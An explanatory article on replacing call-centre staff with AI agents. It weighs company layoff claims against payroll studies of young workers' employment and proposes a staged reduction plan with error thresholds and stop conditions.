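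The bank should have hesitated to cut 45 jobs based on its own figure of 2,000 calls a week. Spread over 45 people, that is 44 calls each per week, or about nine a day. At seven minutes a call, nine calls take roughly an hour. Unless the calls were unusually long, the bot had freed only enough time to remove a handful of jobs.

Salesforce made a much larger cut, of 44%. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that its support workforce had fallen from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, according to Customer Experience Dive. He credited AI agents that had handled millions of conversations. Not all of the 4,000 were dismissed, because the company also said that it had moved hundreds of support staff into areas such as sales and no longer needed to fill support vacancies. Salesforce sells the AI agent that it used, which gave it unusual expertise and a reason to publicise the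 result. Its experience is evidence that a large cut is possible for a firm with a huge volume of enquiries about its own software, but it is weaker evidence for a firm that has to buy its AI agent.

### What employment data show

Company announcements can exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. *What is really happening to jobs*, from the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, notes that some firms that blame AI for layoffs seem to be freeing up cash to invest in AI or correcting for pandemic overhiring. Payroll records avoid this problem because they show who is employed, regardless of the reason the employer gives.

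*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most detailed payroll study. It uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the group where a model could do the most.

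Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the economy.

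The 19% covers occupations from customer service to accounting and software, so it is not specific to telephone staff. SIEPR reports the same pattern for customer service representatives alone, with employment falling among the youngest workers and holding steady or growing among older ones. By contrast, among home health aides, whose work AI can barely do, employment has grown most for the youngest workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (updated October 2026).

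Most of the gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, a separate 2025 study, similarly found that fewer young people without degrees were entering exposed occupations, while those already employed were no more likely to leave. Demand for new recruits looks weak in customer service too. Forrester reports that US job postings in the field are about 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above it, and that pay has stagnated since May 2025.

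Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive and don't prove that AI is the cause. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, once they allow for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap is 2 points in a large government survey, compared with 13 in the ADP records. SIEPR adds that rising interest rates and remote work may have reduced hiring from 2022, when AI models were still too weak to do much of the work. It finds an effect of AI more plausible from 2024.

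Both payroll data and Gartner's survey show that firms are mostly shrinking by not hiring. This spares existing staff, but it can leave a firm short of experienced people in a few years, because fewer beginners are learning to handle the hard calls. If an AI agent takes every easy call, the beginners a firm does hire also lose the calls they would practise on.

### Reducing staff in stages

The broadband company could go about it as follows.

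1. **Choose one type of call.** Rank the types by how many staff minutes they take up, not by how many calls there are, and start with one that takes many minutes and where an error is cheap. Leave out any type on which the AI agent has not reached its accuracy threshold in simulated tests.

2. **Run the live trial with the full staff.** Besides errors, measure total staff minutes per customer in each group, including repeat contacts and handed-over calls. The difference between the groups is the work that the AI agent really removes, so the company no longer has to guess any of the numbers in the workload table. If the trial shows no fall in staff minutes, stop there, however many calls the AI agent resolved.

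3. **Expand to most calls of that type.** Keep sending one easy call in ten to staff at random. In the example this costs about 3% of the total work, and it gives beginners something to practise on. It also keeps the comparison with staff running, so the company will notice if the AI agent gets worse after an update. Wait until the AI agent has been through at least one real peak, such as a price rise.

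4. **Leave vacancies unfilled.** If 30% of the company's 100 staff leave in a normal year, two or three go each month, and it can lose six jobs in under three months without dismissing anybody. Even a 29% reduction would take only about a year. Offer the new checking and supervising jobs to experienced staff first, since they know which answers are wrong.

5. **Consider dismissals last.** They make sense only if the saving has held for several months, the company has no other work for the people, and waiting for them to leave would cost more than redundancy pay and possible rehiring. Then repeat the procedure with the next type of call.

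The company should decide before it starts what would make it stop, because managers who have promised savings will find reasons to continue.

| Warning sign | When to stop cutting |
|---|---|
| Harmful errors by the AI agent | Four or more in a weekly random sample of 100 calls it kept |
| Repeat contacts | More than three percentage points above customers served by staff |
| Overtime, or team leaders answering phones | Two weeks in a row outside a known peak |
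| Handovers of customers who are already frustrated | A rising share for a month, since staff seldom rescue these calls |
| Experienced staff resigning | Faster than in the year before the AI agent |
| Running cost per call the AI agent keeps | Close to the cost of a staff call |

The limit of four errors suits the earlier example, in which an error costs $500 and the AI agent may err on up to 5.7% of the calls it keeps. If its true error rate is 1%, a weekly sample of 100 calls will contain four or more errors less than 2% of the time, so the company would get about one false alarm a year. If the rate has risen to 6%, the company would get an alarm in about six weeks out of seven.

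When an alarm turns out to be real, the company has to send that type of call back to staff while it repairs the AI agent. If it has cut only the 8% of jobs that its workload justified, the remaining staff have about 9% more work than they were hired for, which overtime can cover for a few weeks. If it has cut 29% because it assumed staff would never have to take easy calls again, they have 40% more.
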